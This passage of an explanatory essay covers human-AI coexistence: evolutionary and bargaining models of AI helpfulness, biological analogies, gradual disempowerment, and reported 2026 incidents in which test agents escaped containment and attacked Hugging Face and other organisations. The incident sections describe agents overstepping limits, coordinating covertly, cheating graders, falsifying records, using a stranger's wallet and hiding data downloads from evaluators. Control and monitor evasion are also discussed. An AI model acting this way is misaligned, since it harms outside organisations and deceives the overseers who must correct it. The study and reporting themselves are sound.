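If the formula gives less than 0, no copies help, and if it gives more than 1, all of them do. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are frequent and lower when helping takes a lot of resources. The second term allows for self-directed copies that people restore by mistake, since these benefit from the insurance without helping. The third allows for self-repair, which makes the insurance less necessary.

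With p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and s = 0.98, r is 0.96. The first term is 0.40 and the second about 0.02, so an AI that cannot restore itself has a helpful share of 0.38. If its capacity to restore itself is 5% of the human capacity, the share falls to 0.33, and at 10% it falls to 0.28. The share reaches zero at about 37%, when people can still restore far more than the AI can. Even if the AI cannot restore itself, no helpfulness evolves in this example unless human accuracy, s, is above about 0.78.

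People could also give helpful copies a reward B, measured as a share of m, in normal times. All copies then help if rB is at least c, which in the example means a reward of just over 5% of m. Helpful copies would do as well as the others in normal cycles and much better after a failure. This is the model's most encouraging result, although the total reward would grow with the number of copies.

### When some help is too little

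Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies speed up human population growth, that self-directed copies slow it, and that both effects increase with the number of AI copies per person. Human growth per generation is

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ is human growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit from helpful copies and β₋ is the harm from self-directed ones. Λ measures how exposed people are to AI, and it rises towards a limit, Λ∞, as AI becomes more abundant. At that limit, human growth stays positive only when the helpful share f is greater than (β₋ − γ/Λ∞)/(β₊ + β₋). For example, if β₊ and β₋ are both 1 and γ/Λ∞ is 0.36, f must exceed 0.32.

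No mechanism makes natural selection favour this required share, because selection depends on what makes AI lineages grow rather than on what people need. In the example, humans receive the required 0.32 only if the AI's own restoration capacity is below about 6% of humans' capacity. Between 6% and 37%, some copies still help, but humanity shrinks. People in that range might see AI systems running clinics and repairing water mains, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the relationship was sound.

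The decline also requires that AI can outgrow humans without their support. If M is the number of AI generations in a human generation, between 25 and 120, the condition is M[p log hA + (1 − p) log m] > γ. This is fairly easy to meet. Suppose an unaided failure destroys 90% of a lineage that otherwise grows by 6% per AI generation. Over 49 normal AI generations the lineage grows about seventeenfold, so even after one failure it is 74% larger than at the start, an increase few human populations have matched in one human generation.

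Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of the main quantities, always assuming no self-repair, to see how often the helpful share would be large enough. It was in 2.4% of them. Making any one range of values more favourable raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7%. A reward of 20% in normal times raised it from 2.4% to 36.4%. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, so the percentages are not probabilities of survival. They do suggest that improving inspection or reducing what AI systems give up by being helpful would rarely be enough alone.

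### Two populations in a race

A larger human population may be able to restore more AI. Helpfulness would then be more valuable to AI lineages, and more helpfulness would let the population grow further. A falling population would set off the same process in reverse.

Lo and Zhao simulated this race 1,000 times from identical starting conditions, varying only the random timing of shared failures. The AI could partly restore itself, and at first too few copies were helpful. People still multiplied because AI was scarce, which gradually raised the share of helpful copies. In 52% of runs, that share passed 0.32, the level needed for both populations to keep growing, within ten human generations (roughly 250 to 300 years).

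One run that went well for humans had five shared failures in the first human generation, while a run that went badly had only one. The failures held back the AI population and gave the human population time to grow, so more reliable AI could be more dangerous at this stage. The 52% depends on numbers that Lo and Zhao chose, but the spread of results is a reason not to judge such a relationship by its first decades.

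In another simulation, the AI could not restore itself, and people chose which copies to restore with 80% accuracy. The helpful share was 0.20, below the 0.32 that humans needed. As AI multiplied, the human population declined, leaving fewer people to restore copies. Each failure then caused a larger loss of AI copies until the AI population collapsed. The human population recovered, people restored AI again, and the cycle repeated. The helpful share stayed at 0.20 throughout, so the collapse did not make the next AI population more helpful.

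Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, an AI without self-repair cannot drive the human population to zero. But their model allows a population to recover from any decline short of zero, whereas a few thousand scattered survivors might die out or forget how to make computer chips. A decline through lower birth rates would be gentler than one through famine, but a crash that killed a large share of humanity would be a catastrophe even if the population later recovered.

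### How the insurance lapses

Growth in AI numbers can end helpfulness without any new technology. Suppose the AI's own restoration capacity is 5% of the human one, and a fixed number of repair crews and spare chips must serve every copy. If the AI population doubles, human help per copy halves, so the ratio rises to 10% and the helpful share falls from 0.33 to 0.28. This applies to repairs that use scarce resources such as chips. The simulated race instead assumes repairs like a software patch, which can restore any number of copies.

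AI lineages could also spend resources on repairing themselves. If hH is 1 in the example, each unit of resources spent on helping people yields about 19 units of restoration. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than that, natural selection favours dropping help altogether. The change is abrupt because the two forms of insurance do the same job and lineages that use the more efficient one grow faster.

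People may also fail to check which copies helped, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. If some people check with 98% accuracy and the rest restore copies at random, about 57% of people must check before any helpfulness evolves, even when AI does no self-repair. About 90% must check before helpfulness reaches 0.32. People who skip the checks do better than those who make them, so checking dies out unless checkers get enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people already check.

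Lo and Zhao assume that people inherit the habit of checking, which poorly describes how governments or companies work. A tax-funded inspectorate could check on everyone's behalf, as food inspectors do. Countries would still face the free-rider problem, since each might leave the checking to its neighbours.

People could also control copies directly, by limiting how much a copy reproduces if they judge it to be self-directed. In Lo and Zhao's example, the inspectors misjudge 10% of copies. Helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, faking help well enough to fool every inspector takes 15%, and reproducing outside human control takes 20%. The table gives growth relative to a self-directed copy that nobody punishes.

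| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Fakes help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Real helpfulness grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Under harsher penalties, fakers do better than helpful copies because inspectors never punish fakers but still punish some helpful copies by mistake. Real systems provide some evidence of this. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face case also tried to fool their grader.

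In another population model, control also works best in moderation. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates humans and AI that supply each other's needs under an outside authority. With suitable governance, the partnership is stable and neither side dominates. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, lock both sides into a relationship of little benefit, or suppress their freedom to develop. But the model builds governance in as a stabilising force, so it does not explain why people would continue to maintain it.

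Good behaviour can also outlast the controls that produced it, which makes it hard to interpret. In three simulated cases, Lo and Zhao removed the controls and measured the helpful share over the next human generation. It averaged at least 87%, although natural selection favoured shares of 20%, 38% and 48%. Getting close to those levels typically took between 12 and 45 human generations. An AI population could therefore behave well for a century after people stopped supervising it and still be moving towards a helpful share too small for humans to survive.

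### AI that can plan

The model's largest omission may be strategic reasoning. An AI that understood its position might help people only until it could repair itself, or it might try to influence the officials who decide which systems to restore. The effect of AI on human growth is also an assumption, since the model doesn't include food, wages or politics.

The model also assumes that copies act independently. If all copies in a lineage act together, either all help or none do. In the first example, all would help as long as the AI's own restoration capacity was below about 6.5% of humans' capacity. At 5%, people would be better off than with independent copies, only a third of which would help. At 10%, people would get no help.

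In Mohseni's bargaining model, which does cover an AI that pursues goals, dependence also protects people only for a time. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for people could produce 70% of its full output without them. Their cooperation adds the other 30%, so the AI would give up at most 30% of all resources to keep it. If people need 20% to be as well off as they were before AI, a deal is possible. It becomes impossible once the AI can produce 80% alone. Greater intelligence doesn't change the most the AI would give up unless it also makes the AI more independent.

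Even an AI that cannot function without people may not have to offer them much in return. If several countries can supply the same repairs, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Mohseni concludes that dependence gives leverage only to a supplier that nobody can undercut, such as a group of countries that jointly control chip production. The rest of humanity would then rely on that group's goodwill.

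Competition between AI systems can also erode helpfulness when the systems have goals. Suppose helpful systems leave 30% of their resources to people and harmful ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 80% of harmful systems and confiscate 60% of their resources, harmful systems lose 48% on average. This is more than the 30% that helpful systems give up, so helpfulness survives. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as harmful systems spread. By Mohseni's formula, harmful systems take over once they make up more than 37.5% of the population. This is a good reason to use human monitors or a separately built AI.

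### What other species suggest

Some people are more optimistic and expect a misaligned AI to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, as animals with conflicting interests often do with each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents close to their young, people swim away from jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. In their view, greater ability would make it easier for an AI to work around humans as well as to attack them, so greater ability is no reason to expect more attacks.

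This argument relies on pairs of species, most of which have little to fight over, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a powerful species wants another's habitat. People have wiped out many forest species without any hostility towards them. Greater ability also favours seizing land over avoiding conflict, because it makes seizure easier, and only seizure gives the stronger side the land.

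Cooperation in nature can last without goodwill. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* notes that each partner gains by contributing less, yet finds microbial partnerships common across many habitats. Many may have begun as hostile relationships, according to *Coevolutionary transitions from antagonism to mutualism explained by the Co-Opted Antagonist Hypothesis*. Early conflict with AI would therefore not rule out a later partnership.

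The closest parallel to Lo and Zhao's mechanism is the exchange between plants and root fungi. *Coevolution and the Effects of Climate Change on Interacting Species* reports that the plant *Medicago truncatula* gives more carbohydrate to the fungi that benefit it most, and that the fungi favour the roots that give them the most. Selective rewards can thus keep both partners useful without either understanding the arrangement. The comparison holds only while AI needs what people provide.

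When one partner stops needing the other, the results are much worse. Mohseni gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors had mitochondria, the structures that descend from free-living bacteria and supply energy in most complex cells. It acquired another way to do the work that its mitochondrion still did, and then lost the mitochondrion completely, which ended that partner's line in that host after a very long partnership. When tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses and mules in the United States, most of their population disappeared, though they did not die out.

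Hardship can also end a partnership. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids. The partnership broke down under stress that threatened both, and becoming independent may have been the best way to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, frequent failures make AI more helpful because people are there to repair the damage. A war or pandemic that disabled data centres and killed the engineers would be more like the bacterial case, and would favour AI that could repair itself.

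A harmful phase is also not a reliable sign of how a partnership will end. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, many simulated partnerships between plants and fungi passed through a parasitic phase before settling into stable cooperation, while others went from parasitism to extinction. About 8% of the simulated environments had a stable pattern in which the relationship kept switching between cooperation and parasitism.

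### Would a merger be safer?

Some people argue that only a merger of humans and AI can last. They compare it to a cell and its mitochondria, which usually can't live without each other. They expect open conflict to end with one side winning, and they think enslaved or isolated AI would become too useful to keep confined. Their case against rule by AI is weaker, because their main objection is that people would lose their say. That would make such rule undesirable but not unstable.

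The mitochondrion is also a poor model for a partnership of equals. Mohseni notes that most of its genes moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which gave the host control. A merger between humans and AI could likewise last a billion years with humans under the AI's control.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how humans and AI might merge. Natural selection can act on a human and an AI as a unit only if children inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes. A society could arrange this by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copying the parents' algorithms to their children's devices. Pairs that worked well together would leave more descendants, and over time each partner would become more dependent on the other. Eventually the pairs might stay together without the requirement.

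Outside selection can preserve a partnership that competition would destroy, as an experiment with red and green bacteria illustrates. Researchers put both strains in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they emptied half of the wells and refilled them from the rest. When they chose the wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived.

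Someone would have to select the human-AI pairs, and Rainey worries about malevolent manipulation. A government could favour obedient pairs as easily as happy ones. The scheme also requires AI to reproduce at the pace of human families, while companies can copy a model thousands of times in a day. An AI lineage that reproduced outside the scheme would soon outnumber one that waited for children to be born.

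Even a successful merger of humans and AI might not protect what people care about. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human-AI pairs could evolve under pressures "increasingly opaque to human values". Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a pair could have some properties of a single organism without being a single mind. The human and the AI might then still disagree.

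A more modest proposal is to design AI so that it needs people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers programming systems to work properly only if humans are doing well. It predicts that competition will favour systems that get around this requirement, because it slows them down, but suggests the measure could help in the short term. That seems right. Designed dependence would be most useful for gaining time, provided people used that time to build inspections and rewards that still worked when the dependence weakened.

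### Scenario: rise and collapse

In a scenario of rise and collapse, AI expands at human expense, fails for lack of human support, and then grows again. Suppose AI systems run most of the world's farms, ports and power stations, but only people can restart a chip factory after a serious fault. About one AI system in five does anything useful for people. Over 150 years, data centres fill the river valleys where electricity is cheapest. Food becomes expensive, couples have fewer children, and the population falls from eight billion to three billion. The number of engineers who can restart a chip factory falls from 400,000 to 20,000.

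Then a fault in a shared network stops nine tenths of the systems within a week. After earlier faults, engineers had most of them running again in a month, but this time there are too few engineers, and most of the systems never restart. Harvesting machines stand idle, and 40 million people starve in the first winter.

The survivors move back into the valleys and learn to farm. Four generations later there are six billion people, and universities are training chip engineers again. A city finds an old AI model in an archive and restarts it to run the trams. It works so well that other cities ask for copies, and nobody checks what else the copies do with their computing time. Eighty years later, farmers near the dams notice that their electricity bills have doubled.

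## How harm from AI is detected, stopped and repaired

When the cities in that scenario copied the old tram model, nobody checked what else it was doing. Coexistence with conflict can last only if people notice harm from AI, stop it, repair the damage and make the next case less likely. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into or disrupted the systems of outside organisations, which gives some evidence of how well people do this. Most of these cases began in tests, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that ran the agents.

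### Noticing the harm

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

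Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July, as Dubach recounts, and announced the attack on 16 July. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its staff found evidence that the company's own agents were involved.

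OpenAI had detected earlier warning signs, but nobody put them together in time. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, the security team found that agents had taken control of the service. The leaders of that response did not realize that agents were working together.

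People outside OpenAI also saw some of these signs. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that agents were using for messages, and that one agent posted a way around the deletions. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters later described more than ten other websites that the agents had used in this way. Such messages would have looked like spam to a volunteer moderator, and only OpenAI could have known that they came from agents that were supposed to be isolated.

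Quieter harm can take months to find. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents by mid-October. OpenAI had just published four cases from June, three of which it had found only in August or September. In one of the listed incidents, on 26 June, a model found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

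Such delays make trends hard to judge. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, which could mean that OpenAI's safeguards have since improved or that the company has not yet found the later cases. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and investigators find a quarter of them within two months and the rest later. The counts for the latest two months will then always be two or three each, so incidents will appear to have fallen by about 75% even though the actual rate is constant.

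The table compares six cases. CTech reported Anthropic's disclosure. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) covers the case of WorkOS, an American software company. The last case, from TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, happened during ordinary office work.

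| Case | Date in 2026 | Harm | Time to detection | Who noticed | Response | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Theft of code and credentials | At most two days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | End of the test, withdrawal of the model, rebuilt servers | Another OpenAI model got out in September |
| OpenAI model with a stranger's wallet | 26 June | Unauthorised purchase | Over two months | OpenAI | Stronger security controls | Further incidents up to 6 October |
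| Anthropic models | From April | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Up to four months | Anthropic | Disclosure on 30 July | Three separate cases |
| Agents at Epoch AI | 20 October | Attempts to get confidential data | Noticed while under way | Epoch AI | Block on direct access | Agents tried other routes |
| A researcher's hacking tool at WorkOS | 25 October | Theft of customer data | Five days | An employee | Investigation with an outside firm | Not known |
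| Coding assistant in a company | Reported in November | Exposure of passwords | Up to three weeks | A monitoring product | Advice to change the passwords | Ten sessions |

The WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system only after the mass download had finished. The wallet purchase would not have caused such a surge. Monitoring for unusual volume will therefore tend to miss an agent that does one harmful thing and then resumes its normal work.

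### Stopping it

OpenAI's first attempt to stop its agents failed within days. The company took the compromised service offline on 5 July and closed the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. These agents came from a model that had been in training while the first board existed, and repairing the system had not removed the habits the model learned there.

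The second attempt went further. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had found still running. The whole process took nine days, although OpenAI owned both the model and the computers.

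The attack had also begun to fade before OpenAI knew about it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not explain why. Hugging Face cut off access the following day. The July attack is therefore weak evidence that defenders can halt 700 determined agents.

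The safety filters of commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese model on its own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) mentions that OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests.

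These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But few people outside OpenAI depended on an unreleased model. If the same fault appeared in a system that scheduled surgery for a thousand hospitals, switching it off could kill patients, and managers would have a strong reason to wait for better evidence before doing so.

### Repairing the damage

Hugging Face could repair most of what the agents had damaged. It rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or data.

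Stolen information is harder to recover. At WorkOS the tool took names, telephone numbers and parts of conversations with customers. The security researcher testing the tool came forward, and WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool had carried out the attack. He said he had deleted everything and shared nothing, but a victim can rarely be certain that no copy remains.

Sometimes nobody can tell the victims that they were harmed. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI's agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside websites. OpenAI had removed the link between the images and the users' accounts to protect privacy, so it could not work out whom to warn. The article also reports Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese's announcement that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to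 the national health data portal in June. An exposed medical record cannot be made useless in the way that a stolen password can be by changing it.

A repair can also look complete when it isn't. In one of the June cases on OpenAI's list, a model changed an organisation's internal system and kept its access after the changes had been undone. It downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators.

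Compensation has been slow and uncertain. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence and for the details of the attack. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that American hacking law covers only people who break in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. The Jerusalem Post reported that a coalition of American states demanded accountability in August and that an investigation followed. Salib and Goldstein would let courts fine an AI that owns property, but these agents owned nothing, so any claim has to be against the company.

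### Making it rarer

OpenAI traces the July attack partly to tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they tried.

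Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that this is a general danger, because a grader that fails to detect cheating rewards it.

Developers have some simple remedies, such as removing impossible tasks, letting agents report that they are stuck, and monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI also found that agents in the test could become over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. The July agents ran without these protections because the test was meant to measure their full abilities.

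The monitors can also fail. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the agents' records they evaluated. On 6 October, five days after OpenAI resumed training, a model responsible for checking results tried to upload fraudulent reports. Later that month Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, announced that they had found new weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

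Outside evaluators can check OpenAI's own account, but so far OpenAI has set the terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on one week in July. Their brief excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and they say these agents are often unreliable. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigations to establish which training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the planned remedies would work. Investigators would need much deeper access to do this.

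Fixing the problem completely at one company would not stop incidents elsewhere. The Epoch AI and WorkOS cases both came after OpenAI had tightened its controls, and neither involved OpenAI's test systems. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents in a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, about 80 of every 1,000 runs would involve such actions. Cutting the rate a hundredfold would reduce this to fewer than one, but the total would return to about 80 if companies then did 100 times as many runs.

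### Whether this is conflict at all

The July attack was a conflict between humans and AI in the broad sense. But bargaining and retaliation require parties with lasting aims, which these agents may not have had. They were trying to pass a test. Most already had a passing answer and continued the attack because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they got it. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents demanded nothing from Hugging Face, and each stopped when its run ended, so threatening them with a later penalty would have had little effect.

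Other evidence looks more like conflict because, whatever their motives, the agents knowingly worked against the limits people had set. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They studied how to falsify their records so the grader would not notice the cheating. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted an order to go ahead within six minutes.

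The cases at other companies are closer to accidents. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet (Tom's Guide, *AI agents are going rogue*, 2026). Some models had been told they were in a simulation. If a model attacks a real company because it treats the company as simulated, the attack is a mistake, but it does as much harm as a deliberate one.

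At Epoch AI, researchers from another firm had given about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop, but had not told them to hack anything. Epoch AI set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made more than 200 attempts to reach confidential test records. They could write to staff, but they had no instruction or authority to settle for less than the answers.

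The 2026 cases are therefore much better evidence about repair than about bargaining. People need to detect and contain a dangerous program whether or not it counts as an opponent. But their success in those cases is weak evidence of how they would fare against an AI with lasting goals, which might wait to act until it could prevent people from repairing the damage.

### Ordinary accidents or early warnings

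In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They expect people to keep control through familiar means such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. They mainly recommend building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, so that safety does not depend on any single barrier.

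Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. Hugging Face contained the attack itself, and by October OpenAI had found nothing more severe in its wider review of its agents' activity. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at a security company, argues that the incidents repeat a familiar lesson, that telling an agent not to enter a system is no substitute for blocking its access. Satter and Seetharaman say the agents' use of other websites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. An AI-generated label in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classes further escapes at OpenAI as a hazard because no actual harm was identified.

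OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. On this view, the damage was limited by the abilities and goals these agents happened to have, and future agents may do more. The harm done before detection depends on how fast agents do damage and how long detection takes. If agents did damage ten times as fast, OpenAI's eight-day delay would have to fall to about 19 hours to keep the harm the same.

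Defenders can use faster AI too, as Hugging Face did, but not everyone has its resources. Schools, charities and small towns can remain easy targets even in a society that is resilient on average. AI agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that agents linked to OpenAI made unauthorised test edits at Wikipedia, and that their millions of automated requests may have contributed to an outage in May.

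The two sides disagree mostly about future AI. In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind AI 2027 agreed that AI so far behaves like a normal technology, and that a far more general AI would not if it arrived within a few years. The incidents of 2026 fit both views. If incidents were detected sooner and the worst ones stopped getting larger, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A fall in the number of incidents would be weaker evidence if the largest ones kept getting larger.

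### How far such an incident is from extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists six barriers that would have to fail before AI destroyed humanity or permanently took away its future. The table applies them to the July attack.

| Barrier | In July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Failed: agents cheated and went beyond their task |
| Evaluation | Partly failed: graders had rewarded earlier cheating |
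| Containment | Failed: agents reached the internet and Hugging Face |
| Governance | Partly failed: staff let the test continue after a warning |
| Intervention | Worked, but late |
| Preservation or recovery | Worked |

Extinction would have taken more than these two failures. In the same analysis, the harm would also have to spread on a large scale and become a catastrophe for civilisation, and each step is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The agents stole code and credentials from one company, and nothing they did came close to threatening the food, water or health of whole populations.

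*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. It found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but could not rule it out. An AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they did not stop it. The July agents showed some ability to deceive and none of the other three. They ran on OpenAI's computers and could not have kept running without them.

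RAND's first condition does not apply to every catastrophe, because people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI wanting to kill them. The failure-mode analysis treats this loss of control as a separate path that can begin without a disaster.

The analysis gives no probability of extinction, and multiplying the chances that each barrier fails could be badly misleading. Suppose intervention fails in one large incident in 100, and recovery also fails in one in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one incident in 10,000. But if the same AI network runs the emergency services and the backup systems, recovery might fail in half the cases where intervention does, so both would fail in one incident in 200. That difference would matter far more than a modest improvement in either barrier. Hospitals and power companies can reduce the risk of both failing together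 by keeping backups, and staff who know how to use them, independent of the network they may have to restore.

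## How humans could lose influence without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation through small, ordinary improvements in AI, even if AI systems never combine to seize power. This might happen without any event like the break-in at Hugging Face, which left records that investigators could study and an attacker that engineers could shut down.

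The argument is that institutions have reason to serve the people they depend on. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and writers need readers. This gives people leverage, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI does these jobs better and for less money, institutions lose little by ignoring people. Nobody has to plan this, since each employer that replaces its staff may only want to save money.

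### Getting what you can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano published a forerunner of this argument, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented. AI systems improve by trial and error, so they improve fastest at tasks where someone can measure the results.

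Christiano expects goals that are easy to measure to diverge from what people actually want as AI takes over more decisions. An automated police force might reduce complaints by hiding its failures. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. For a while, people could respond with better measures and new rules. Later, the system would become too complex for them to repair without AI, which would again pursue something easy to measure. People would meanwhile be getting richer, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

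Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his essay describes "going out with a bang", in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well while that helps them and stop once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once.

Kulveit and colleagues describe something closer to the whimper scenario, but they add a separate cause. Institutions could stop serving people because they no longer need people to function, even if every AI did what its developer wanted.

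### The economy

Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. Comparative advantage may leave them some work after AI outperforms them, but it does not guarantee a wage they can live on. As wages fall, people buy less, and companies have more reason to produce for AI-run businesses.

Suppose a port replaces its 2,000 dockworkers with machines. Before, the dockworkers could close the port by striking, so the owners had to listen to them about safety and pay. Afterwards, the dockworkers can only protest outside the gates. The town's shops lose customers, and a developer turns the empty high street into a warehouse for spare parts.

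People may lose influence over their work before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts that they will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team might win because it is faster, yet produce work that expresses different values than its human members would have expressed alone. For example, a newspaper might keep all its reporters while its stories gradually come to reflect an AI assistant's view of what matters. The study suggests this could happen across whole economies, a much larger claim than saying it happens in individual conversations.

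Governments may also fail to react because the decline is slow. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which politicians repeatedly rescue industries in visible trouble while people's part in the economy shrinks unnoticed. The paper is speculation about the middle of the century, but sudden crises already draw more attention than gradual ones. A hospital chain's bankruptcy gets an emergency debate, while a 1% annual fall in wages may not, even though it would leave wages 26% lower after thirty years.

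### The state

A government that gets its money from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. *Position* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which earns most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from its citizens' work. The paper argues that countries should tax AI use before their governments lose the incentive to do so.

The record of oil states supports part of this. Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens little political power, but both have used oil money for schools, hospitals and public jobs. People can therefore live fairly well without economic leverage, though their welfare depends on their rulers' choices. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

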